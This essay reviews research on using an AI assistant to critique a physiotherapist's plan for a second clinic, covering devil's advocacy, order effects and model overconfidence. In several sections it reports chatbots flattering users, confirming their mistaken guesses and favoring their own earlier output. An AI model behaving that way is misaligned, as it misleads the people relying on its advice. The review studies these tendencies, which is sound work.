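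Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared the two. Participants considered a compensation case and saw preprogrammed arguments that seemed to come from three other people. Two agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. For some participants, the third argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases.

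Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, say that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Their own experiment measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. People either knew that the devil's advocate held the assigned view, knew that the devil's advocate held the opposite view, or had no sign of the devil's advocate's real opinion. A sincere dissenter got better results than any of these. Assigning criticism seems to weaken it, since even a devil's advocate who believed the objections did worse than a sincere dissenter.

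Assigned criticism may also need some real disagreement to be effective. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. In some groups, all three people had started with the same preference, while other groups were mixed. A devil's advocate reduced escalation of commitment in the mixed groups. A physiotherapist who is already keen on the clinic and talks only to an assistant is more like the groups that agreed from the start.

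### What kind of critic an assistant is

A critique prompt makes the assistant a devil's advocate. The physiotherapist assigned the role herself, and she knows the assistant would have found objections to an excellent clinic too. If she reacts as people did to human devil's advocates, she may put her effort into finding reasons why the objections don't apply to her. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people who truly disagree stimulate others' thinking, and that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending.

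An assistant can also object without being asked. Suppose she requests a plan and the reply opens with a warning that the rent would exceed any likely income. That is closer to sincere dissent, because the warning depends on the figures she supplied. She could encourage this by asking for a verdict ("Should I open this clinic, and what decided it?"), which leaves the assistant free to approve. But a model inclined to agree with its users may approve too readily. The comparison with sincere dissent is only an analogy, since Nemeth's participants believed they were dealing with people.

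The source of an argument may matter less when the argument is specific. In an experiment covered in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, 955 people each described a belief that most experts would reject, such as a secret government collaboration, and GPT-4o argued against it in two rounds of conversation. Belief fell whether or not people realized they were talking to an AI, and PsyPost quotes the conclusion that tailored reasoning matters far more than who delivers it. This is encouraging for people who give an assistant plenty of detail, but the AI was arguing against claims that were probably false, so the experiment could not show whether people would resist equally fluent arguments against something true.

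In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 140 people sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People chose a category, received help from an AI and then chose again. For one group, the AI acted as a devil's advocate. It always highlighted words that counted against the person's choice and suggested another category, even when its own prediction matched that choice.

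People were right about 80% of the time without help. When the AI was right 90% of the time, people who got constant criticism were less accurate than those who just saw its recommendation. A recommendation shows people when the AI agrees with them, which is useful if the AI is usually right, but constant criticism hides that agreement. With an AI that was right only 65% of the time, Ma and colleagues found that showing evidence for and against every category worked best.

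### When the assistant confirms a wrong guess

An assistant that doesn't object often agrees instead. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied both kinds in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Many guess something like "even numbers that go up by two" and look for other examples that fit, such as 8-10-12. In Batista and Griffiths's version, the rule is only that all three numbers are even, so 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the real rule.

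Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the puzzle uses only whole numbers from 1 to 20. Eight sequences fit the narrow rule, even numbers that go up by two, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. The broad rule, any three even numbers in any order, fits 1,000 sequences, including those with repeats. If the chatbot draws a sequence at random from those that follow the rule, the chance of 8-10-12 is 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. Seeing 8-10-12 should multiply the odds in favor of the narrow rule by 125, so someone who had given that rule a 10% chance should now give it about 93%.

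But if the chatbot picks sequences to match the person's guess, it will show 8-10-12 whichever rule is correct, so the example isn't evidence and the estimate should stay at 10%. Someone who doesn't know how the chatbot chose the example will still move to 93%. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that, across a population of ideal reasoners, examples chosen to fit each person's guess don't change the average belief in any rule, but they do make individuals more certain of their own guesses.

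They then ran the puzzle with 557 people and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, people saw a sequence, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the rule was to be right. The chatbot chose the second and third sequences differently for different groups.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
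| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise people's thinking, 11.8% found the rule.

Contradicting people clearly lowered their confidence, but the evidence that it helped them find the rule is much weaker. The difference between 14.1% and 8.4% could easily be due to chance, and the difference between 14.1% and 5.9% was significant only on a one-sided test. Still, most people in every group were wrong, so losing confidence usually made them better calibrated. Among those who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the chatbot confirmed their guesses and fell by 15.8 points when it contradicted them.

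Random sequences helped people about twice as often as contradictions did, possibly because a contradiction rules out the current guess but not similar ones. After 2-8-14, someone who had guessed "goes up by two" can switch to "even numbers in rising order", which is also wrong. A sequence such as 18-4-10 would rule out both guesses. The comparison is slightly uncertain because about 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

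This suggests looking at examples that nobody chose for their outcome, which neither workflow includes. A list of objections is chosen to oppose her idea, just as a glowing plan is chosen to support it. One equivalent of the random sequences would be every clinic in her professional association that opened a second site five years ago. She could ask the assistant to help her collect and summarize those cases. She would need to check them, because an assistant's examples may be wrong, whereas every sequence in the puzzle followed the rule.

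### Correcting people only when they are wrong

Corrections can improve results considerably when the critic knows which ideas are mistaken. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two programs for training a machine-learning model, each with four planted mistakes. The students knew the basics but were not experts. They wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the model with a chatbot's help. Every student used a chatbot that endorsed mistaken ideas for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other.

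With the correcting chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing every mistake would have brought. With the agreeable one, they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often, but they spent much more of their time following bad advice from the agreeable one. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

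The correcting chatbot also shifted students' wrong beliefs in the right direction without significantly changing their confidence in beliefs that were already right. The physiotherapist needs the same selectivity, but in the study it depended on a hidden model that had the solutions to both programs and used them to identify each student's misconceptions before the chatbot replied. An assistant will have no such solutions for her clinic, so it will object to some things she has right and miss some she has wrong.

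She also may not notice when an assistant is too agreeable. In interviews afterward, 71% of the students said they had noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated them about equally helpful and reliable. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, three experiments on political topics found that talking to an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme. Batista and Griffiths add that these people also became more certain and rated themselves as more intelligent, yet judged the agreeable replies better in quality. In Cheng and colleagues' research on personal conflicts, people who talked to a sycophantic model grew more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, but trusted the model more.

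Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, warns that such findings depend on what the chatbot is compared with. It may look sycophantic and harmful compared with strangers on Reddit or an AI instructed to condemn the user, but harmless or even helpful compared with a sympathetic spouse or brooding alone. Without an assistant, the physiotherapist might realistically turn to her sister, who wants her to be happy and knows nothing about commercial leases. Even mild objections from an assistant could be an improvement on that.

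### Answers and questions

An AI critic can also ask questions and leave people to find the problems themselves. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioral science to public policy, compared this approach with ordinary chatbot help in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). It randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and US to four groups. One group had no chatbot, another could use a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash if they wanted to, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering each question. The fourth group had the same requirement, but their chatbot was told to withhold answers and ask questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

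For the sunk-cost test, people imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club's annual meeting and then learned that a library was offering a better room free. Some were told they had already paid a nonrefundable $300 or £300, and others only a $30 or £30 deposit. BIT measured how much more often people stuck with the hotel after paying the larger amount. For the anchoring test, people considered whether more or fewer than either 100 or 50,000 babies are born in the United States each day, and then estimated the number.

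BIT also tested outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. People imagined being taxi drivers who had taken the route with the lower risk of delay, and BIT measured how much more often they abandoned that route after it had made a passenger miss a flight. The table shows the size of each bias (smaller is better). Some figures were calculated from BIT's regression results.

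| Bias | No chatbot | Optional chatbot | Required chatbot | Chatbot that asked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (difference in births per day) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The required chatbot significantly reduced all three biases. The optional one significantly reduced only anchoring, and the one that asked questions significantly reduced none. Prompting people to reflect seems to have helped less than telling them something specific, for instance that the library is the better choice whatever they have already paid. However, the questions helped people judge more consistently across two versions of the trolley problem, in which they can sacrifice one person to save five.

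The anchoring result probably overstates how much a chatbot would help someone with a business plan. The United States has about 9,900 births a day, a figure that a language model can supply. Among people who had seen the anchor of 100, the median estimate was about 600 without a chatbot and about 8,800 with the required one. The chatbot may have replaced people's estimates instead of making them less susceptible to anchors. It can't supply a known figure for the number of appointments at a clinic that doesn't exist yet.

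Requiring people to use the chatbot also made one bias worse. When BIT added a clearly inferior magazine subscription to a choice between two others, the chatbot correctly identified it as a decoy meant to push people towards the expensive option, but still recommended the expensive option as the most logical choice. The decoy shifted people's choices more than it did without a chatbot.

BIT retested only one of the chatbot's benefits, the reduction in sunk-cost bias, and found no sign that it lasted. After taking the chatbot away, BIT gave people a new sunk-cost problem about a cinema ticket, and the groups no longer differed significantly. They also did not differ significantly on a new decoy problem about gym classes. The physiotherapist may therefore need fresh objections for her next decision, even if the first set helped her.

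Uneven dropout weakens all these comparisons. In the group without a chatbot, 94% of people finished, compared with 70% of those with the required chatbot and 65% of those whose chatbot asked questions. People who put up with a slow chatbot may differ from those who gave up. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

### Criticizing the person's own reasoning

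A more demanding kind of critique starts from the reasons a person has given. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) built a system for this and tested it on 402 people. For each house they were shown, participants judged whether it had sold for a low, medium or high price, selected the features that supported their choice, such as kitchen quality or living area, and rated their confidence.

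The system then looked for weaknesses in that argument. If someone had left out an important feature, it asked how adding the feature would change their confidence, then told them how much the feature changed its own confidence in their answer and what past sales suggested. It did the same for features that gave poor support, and it raised a different price category if the evidence could also support it. People could revise their answer along the way, but the system never told them which category it would have chosen.

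Tian and colleagues compared an AI that gave a critique with one that recommended an answer. The critique reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people ended up with its answer in 54% of cases instead of 67%. But they also departed more often from its right answers, in 28% of cases instead of 20%. The AI was right on eight of the ten houses on which people had help, so the second change mattered more. On average, the critique led each person to avoid about 0.25 more of the AI's wrong answers and miss about 0.6 more of its right ones.

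Accuracy did not differ significantly between the critique and any other condition, but the recommendations made people more accurate than working alone. If the rates above stayed the same, critique would make people more accurate than recommendations only with an AI that was right less than about 62% of the time, even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the correct one.

The experiment combined criticizing people's arguments with hiding the AI's answer, and part of the fall in overreliance may have come from hiding the answer. People in that group never saw it, so they could agree with the AI's mistakes only by making the same mistakes themselves.

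People also found the critique more mentally demanding, rating it 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for recommendations. Of the 102 who gave a usable opinion, 75 would have preferred a recommendation, and some said the critique gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves. The critique reduced overreliance mainly among people who knew something about the housing market, had a degree or were very familiar with AI. This is mildly encouraging for the physiotherapist, who knows her field. However, the critique came from a statistical model that filled in fixed sentences and drew on records of actual house sales. A language model's objections to a clinic would be more varied but rest on weaker evidence.

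Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, studied a task closer to planning a clinic. Their 21 participants built an investment portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old, choosing from 31 funds. With one assistant, they wrote what they planned to buy or sell and why, and the assistant inserted its feedback into their text in bold. The other assistant recommended funds.

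Feedback on people's own reasoning led to slightly better portfolios and fitted better with how they were thinking. Recommendations gave them more new ideas and took less effort. Participants split evenly over which they preferred, and the difference in results is tentative because there were only 21 of them. The physiotherapist could use both approaches for different purposes. A draft in her own words would give the assistant her actual reasoning to examine, but asking it for a plan would be more likely to turn up an option she had missed, such as sharing premises with a doctor.

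### Objections that move people in either direction

People may accept objections too easily. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 130 people in Japan judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, they could save five people by pulling a switch that sends a trolley towards one person. In the other, they could save five by pushing a man off a footbridge. After judging each action, they watched a recording of ChatGPT writing arguments for the opposite judgment, read the arguments aloud and judged again.

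About 32% of people reversed their judgment about the switch dilemma, and 37% reversed theirs about the footbridge dilemma. Everyone saw arguments for the side they had not taken, so these reversals can't show that people came closer to the truth, even if one answer is correct.

It is also unclear how much of the change the AI caused. The study had no comparison group that read counterarguments from a human or that judged twice without reading any. Some people may have changed their minds on second thought, or because an experimenter had just reminded them of their answer and shown them why it might be wrong. Tamura and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they treat their tests as exploratory.

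A short calculation shows what such reversals would do to accuracy on yes-or-no questions with a right answer. Let p be the share of people who are right at first, w the share of wrong people who switch after an objection, and r the share of right people who switch. Afterward, the share who are right is

p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × w

If everyone in a group hears a serious objection, 70% are right at first, and a third of both the right and the wrong people switch, only about 57% are right afterward. Accuracy improves only if w/r > p/(1 − p), where p is the share of people who are right at first, w is the share of wrong people who switch, and r is the share of right people who switch. The better people's judgment already is, the more selective the objections have to be. When 70% are right at first, people who are wrong have to switch more than 2.3 times as often as people who are right, and when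 90% are right, more than nine times as often.

People can be somewhat selective about when they accept an AI's objection. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants were about 3.7 times as likely to switch their answer when the AI was right to disagree as when it was wrong. But they could check by looking at the photographs again. The physiotherapist can check some objections too, for example by calling the council about parking. She can't do that with an objection such as "you may underestimate how hard it is to manage staff remotely", so her reaction will depend more on how convincing it sounds.

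Confidence may also make the order of the prompts matter. In Tamura and colleagues' study, people who had found a judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it, and so were people who had felt less confident about the switch. Trust in AI made no significant difference. The physiotherapist will probably be least sure about her idea for the clinic before anyone has developed it, so the same objections could sway her more if the critique comes first.

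A registered trial, *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners* (Just, 2025), could provide more direct evidence. It was designed to have people judge an idea with an AI that was supportive, critical, balanced or given no special instructions. Some would rate the idea before and after the conversation, and others only afterward. The plan called for 800 evaluations from people who work in the idea's field and 150 from business students. Data collection was due to end in November 2025, but as of June 2026 the registry listed no results.

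When results appear, they will show whether critical conversations lower people's ratings more than supportive ones raise them, and whether rating an idea first limits the change. They will be less informative about accuracy, because the trial measures a rating's quality partly by how close it is to the group's average. By that measure, someone who correctly saw promise in an unpopular idea would score poorly.

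## How the conversation so far shapes the assistant's critique

The physiotherapist can only weigh the objections she gets. The two workflows may produce different objections because the assistant has different text in its context when it writes them.

### What the model has read at each step

Suppose she ends both workflows with the same third prompt, "Should I sign the lease?"

| Reply | Context under critique first | Context under elaboration first |
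|---|---|---|
| First | Her idea and her request for objections | Her idea and her request for a plan |
| Second | The same, plus the objections and her request for a plan | The same, plus the plan and her request for objections |
| Third | The idea, then the objections, then the plan | The idea, then the plan, then the objections |

A language model writes a reply in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If O stands for the objections, P for the plan and the vertical bar for "given", the model draws its replies from these probabilities:

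- critique first: p(O | idea), then p(P | idea, O)
- elaboration first: p(P | idea), then p(O | idea, P)

Some of the resulting difference is useful, because a plan can address objections raised before it, and objections raised after it can be precise. For example, the assistant might point out that the plan has her treating patients 25 hours a week at the new site when she already works 35 at the old one.

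A human consultant's advice would vary in the same way, so different objections alone don't show bias. Order does harm if it changes the assistant's verdict on the same information, or if the assistant leaves out a serious objection because of what it has already written. A researcher could test whether order changes the verdict by preparing one plan and one list of objections, presenting them in both orders, and checking whether the advice on the lease stays the same.

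### Agreement with the user's evident wishes

If the assistant develops the idea first, the physiotherapist has already requested a plan, corrected the opening hours and asked for cheaper equipment by the time she asks for objections. She may never have written that she wants to open the clinic, but anyone reading the conversation would guess it. Dubois et al. and Parikh both found that models agreed more with users who presented a view as settled, and a single sentence was enough to produce this effect. An hour of planning could have a similar effect without any such sentence, although neither experiment tested that.

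A user who starts by asking for the strongest objections to an idea may also seem to want a reason to drop it. A model that tends to agree with users could then write a weak plan for the idea.

Models may react to hints that would barely affect a person. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a decision task designed for people and added nudges, such as a default option, a suggestion or highlighted information. The nudges influenced the models far more than they influenced people, towards both better and worse choices. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Some recent reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity, but only in some configurations and with a lot of computation. A finished plan resembles a default option because it describes going ahead in detail but not turning the unit down.

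### Consistency with its own earlier text

A model may also continue in the direction of what it has already written, whatever the user wants. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions in pairs. Each model gave three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, after each one. Since every debate has one winner, the estimates should average 50.

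The models' estimates of their own chance of winning averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones, although by then each model had read the other side's case. In 61.7% of the debates, both models gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Telling them that their chance was exactly 50% lowered the first estimate to 50%, but it still rose to 57.1% by the end.

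Unlike the physiotherapist's assistant, these models had a side to defend. They also made each estimate just after writing a speech, before they saw the opponent's latest one. That timing could explain why each model gave extra weight to its own newest arguments, but not why both sides ended up more confident than they began. The physiotherapist would come closest to this setup by asking the assistant how likely the clinic is to succeed just after it has written the plan.

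Models can also become more overconfident when they work without an opponent. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models long programming tasks and asked after every step how likely they were to succeed. Every Claude Sonnet model they tested became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task.

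In another of their experiments, some models did learn from a record of failure. Each model was offered nine programming jobs, one at a time, and gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure among the jobs it accepted. Its earlier results stayed in the context. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many jobs at first, but by the fifth it accepted about half, which was the right proportion. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The two experiments may have turned out differently because the job record included results, while the programming tasks in the other experiment mostly gave the models their own unfinished work. If the physiotherapist has figures for how her first clinic performed against its original budget, adding them to the conversation might improve the critique more than asking the assistant to be tough.

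Models can also give up an answer too easily. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, let models answer a question and then gave them advice from another model. The models were more likely to keep their first answer when it was visible in the context than when it was hidden, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. An assistant might therefore criticize its own plan too gently when the physiotherapist asks for objections, then abandon the plan as soon as she raises one herself, and she would learn little about the clinic from either response.

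Earlier text also influences models more in some tasks than in others. Most of the models Xiao and Yu tested persisted after a dead end, but in Barkett and colleagues' investment experiment, o4-mini did not escalate its commitment when it decided alone.

### Objections that never reach the plan

On the model's side, the main advantage of asking for objections first is that the plan can answer them, but it may not, even when they appear just above it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, studied whether the reasoning a model writes before an answer affects that answer. They cut the reasoning off at eleven points, from beginning to end, and asked for an answer each time. If the early answers matched the final one, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning.

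Another model then searched the reasoning for logical flaws. On a set of commonsense questions, reasoning that followed an early decision contained 0.47 flaws per answer, compared with 0.17 when confidence had built up gradually. On three harder sets of questions, reasoning after an early decision contained only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many flaws as reasoning in which confidence had built up gradually. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. In one case, the model wrote that a person would probably like one option, then chose another.

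Gai and colleagues observed this pattern in two fairly small open models answering multiple-choice questions, and they did not show that deciding early caused the flaws. Still, an assistant given a failure-first prompt could similarly list five dangers and then write the plan it would have written anyway. The physiotherapist can check by asking which line of the plan deals with each objection. If the assistant warned about staffing and the plan has no money for a second physiotherapist, the warning had no effect.

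### Position in the text

Even when two contexts contain the same information, a model may give more weight to whatever comes first or last. *On Psychology of AI* (Hämäläinen, 2025) tested this in January 2025 with 200 pairs of imaginary job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three good traits and three bad ones, but one description began with the good traits and the other with the bad. Three models scored each candidate separately from 1 to 5, without writing out any reasoning.

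| Model | Gave a higher score when good traits came first | Gave a higher score when bad traits came first | Gave equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

When the scores differed, all three models usually favored the candidate whose good traits came last. GPT-4o's preference reversed when it saw both candidates in one prompt and had to pick one. It then chose the candidate whose good traits came first in 65.5% of cases and the other in 31%. On the same task, Gemini had no preference, and Claude refused to choose because the candidates were identical.

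If the assistant gave more weight to whatever came last, its verdict on the lease would be less favorable when it developed the idea first, because that conversation ends with the objections. A tendency to agree with the user or defend its own plan would make the verdict more favorable. These effects could partly cancel out, and their balance could vary between models.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) found an order effect across several turns of a conversation, as in the clinic example. They used a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o estimated the chance that each person was the doctor, were told that one of the two people had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. The models also estimated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery, either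 before or after these questions. Each model worked through the puzzle in 420 separate conversations.

When the question about surgery came first, Claude was 100% sure in all 210 conversations that the person who had operated was the doctor. When it came last, the median estimate was 95%. Vitali and Banaji measured the effect with a rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if neither order tends to produce higher answers and 1 if every answer in one order is higher than every answer in the other. The correlation was .74 for Claude, .54 for GPT-4o and .33 for people who had done the same puzzle in an earlier study. In a second puzzle, about a pilot and a flight attendant, the order changed the models' estimates but not people's.

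Claude's answers differed reliably, as the correlation of .74 reflects, but typically by only about five percentage points. The order that produced 100% also gave the more logical answer. Both models nearly always estimated that no nurses perform surgery, and if that is true, whoever operated must be the doctor. Stating the relevant fact first seems to have made Claude more likely to use it. This gives some support to asking for objections first, because they are then in the context when the model writes the plan.

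All of these models are several generations old, so the effects may differ in size in the assistant the physiotherapist uses. However, *Words Speak Louder Than Order* found that position can still matter in Gemma 4, a newer model.

### How good the objections are

Removing every effect of order would not help much if the assistant's judgment was poor. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge ideas that nobody has carried out yet. Experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Models then had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs, chosen because the researchers were confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher.

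The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were statistically close to guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

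Suppose the physiotherapist thinks the clinic has a 70% chance of succeeding, and an adviser that is right 60% of the time about good and bad ideas alike predicts failure. Her estimate should fall only to

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%

An adviser that was right 77% of the time should lower it to about 41%. The calculation only illustrates how little weight a weak judge's verdict deserves, because nobody has measured how often assistants are right about clinics.

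The test is a limited guide to a model's objections. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The scores also measure agreement with researchers' opinions, not whether the research succeeded, and the researchers agreed with each other only about 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable used little text to reason and could not search the web. Finally, a model could be bad at picking the better of two proposals and still find a flaw in one, such as a budget that leaves out business rates.

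Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it. An assistant that has just written the clinic plan might make a similar mistake by checking whether it covers the premises, staff, costs and first year, as she requested, instead of whether the town needs a clinic.

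Other tests suggest that models are better at working out how to pursue an aim than at choosing one. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better research questions. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models a fixed research problem and let them choose experiments, see the results and choose again. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human expert's attempt with less than half the computing.

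The models in *TasteVal* learned from each result, while the models in *TASTE* judged untested proposals. That difference could explain some of the gap in performance, though the tasks also differed in other ways. The physiotherapist could give her assistant some results, such as booking figures from a treatment room rented in the town one day a week.

The assistant may also be a poor judge of its own plan. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better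 work by people. If the assistant has the same preference, it may find fewer faults in its own plan than in an equally flawed one by the physiotherapist's accountant.

### Starting again in a fresh context

The most thorough remedy is to ask for objections in a fresh context that contains only the bare idea. The objections then come from p(O | idea), so the order in which she requests the documents can't affect them. They will still vary between attempts because the model picks its words partly at random. The drawback is that the assistant can't criticize details it hasn't seen.

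To get those criticisms, she can paste the finished plan into the new chat. This leaves out her corrections, her thanks and the assistant's encouragement. It also puts the plan in her message instead of the assistant's, which can affect how well the assistant notices errors. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui put the same errors either in a user's message or in a model's own output. The 14 models he tested often corrected an error in the user's message but missed it in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty output removed most of the difference. These models did not reason at length before answering, so current assistants may be better at catching their own mistakes.

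A fresh context can also help when a conversation has become long and messy. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or piece by piece over several turns. Average performance was 39% lower when the information came in pieces. The models often made assumptions early, attempted a full answer too soon and then relied on it too much. If the physiotherapist mentions only in her twelfth message that the lease runs for five years, the plan may still rest on an assumption the assistant made after her second. Before she asks for a critique, she could put all the facts into one message in a new chat.

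The plan still has some influence when she pastes it into a new chat, because it includes the figure of 60 appointments a week, an opening date and a confident description of how everything will work. Xiao and Yu found that models continued in the direction of earlier work even when it was attributed to someone else. She can reduce this influence by pasting only the facts and assumptions, such as the rent, the salaries and the expected number of patients, and leaving out the sentences that promote the idea. The assistant's memory feature must also be off, or the new chat may draw on earlier ones.

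### A different model, another owner, or both sides

A different company's model did not write the plan, so using it as the critic should reduce any bias a model has toward its own output. It may also catch mistakes that the first model tends to make. But models share many weaknesses, including the sycophancy that Parikh measured, and models from several companies scored near chance on *TASTE*. If the physiotherapist pastes the whole conversation into the second model, it will see every sign of what she hopes to hear. A different model with the full conversation could therefore give a softer critique than the first model with a fresh context.

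She could instead present the idea as someone else's: "A physiotherapist is deciding whether to open a second clinic. Here is the plan." This gives the model fewer clues about what she wants, as did the neutral questions that reduced sycophancy in Dubois and colleagues' experiment. It might also make the model too harsh. In Vitali and Banaji's second study, the models read about a person who claimed that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. Claude gave this person the lowest possible fairness rating every time, and GPT-4o's typical rating was only one point higher, while people's ratings were much milder.

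Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of statistical reasoning about pilots. But the low accuracy rating may have a simpler explanation. In the first study, the models nearly always estimated that no nurses perform surgery, and if that is true, both people must be doctors and the claim is wrong. This hardly explains the lowest rating for fairness, though. For the physiotherapist, this means that a harsher critique of a stranger's plan is not necessarily more accurate.

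A user who asks for the strongest case on both sides avoids signaling that she wants only praise or only criticism. But in a single reply, the model writes the second case with the first already in its context. She can instead request each case in a separate new chat, then paste both into a third and ask for a verdict. An easy way to check whether the order of the cases affects the verdict is to repeat that last step in another new chat with the order reversed. If the verdict changes, it gives her no reason to favor either side.

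| Remedy | What it removes from the model's side | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Bare idea in a fresh context | The plan and the earlier conversation | No criticism of the plan's details |
| Plan in a fresh context | The earlier conversation | The plan's figures and wording |
| Different model | The critic's preference for its own output | Shared weaknesses and any text she pastes in |
| Idea presented as someone else's | Some signs of what she wants | Everything else in the context, and possible harshness |
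| Both cases, each in a fresh context | The influence of one case on the other | Position effects when a model compares them |

Only remedies that use a fresh context can completely prevent one reply from influencing another. The other remedies make order matter less by weakening a particular bias. Instructions to be critical probably help even less, since the debating models grew more confident even when they were told their exact odds.

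None of this changes what the physiotherapist herself has already read. If she spent Monday evening on the plan, she will read Tuesday's fresh critique with 60 appointments in mind and a staff rota she already likes. But if the assistant writes the plan and the objections to the bare idea in separate chats, she can ask for both on Monday and read the objections before she opens the plan.
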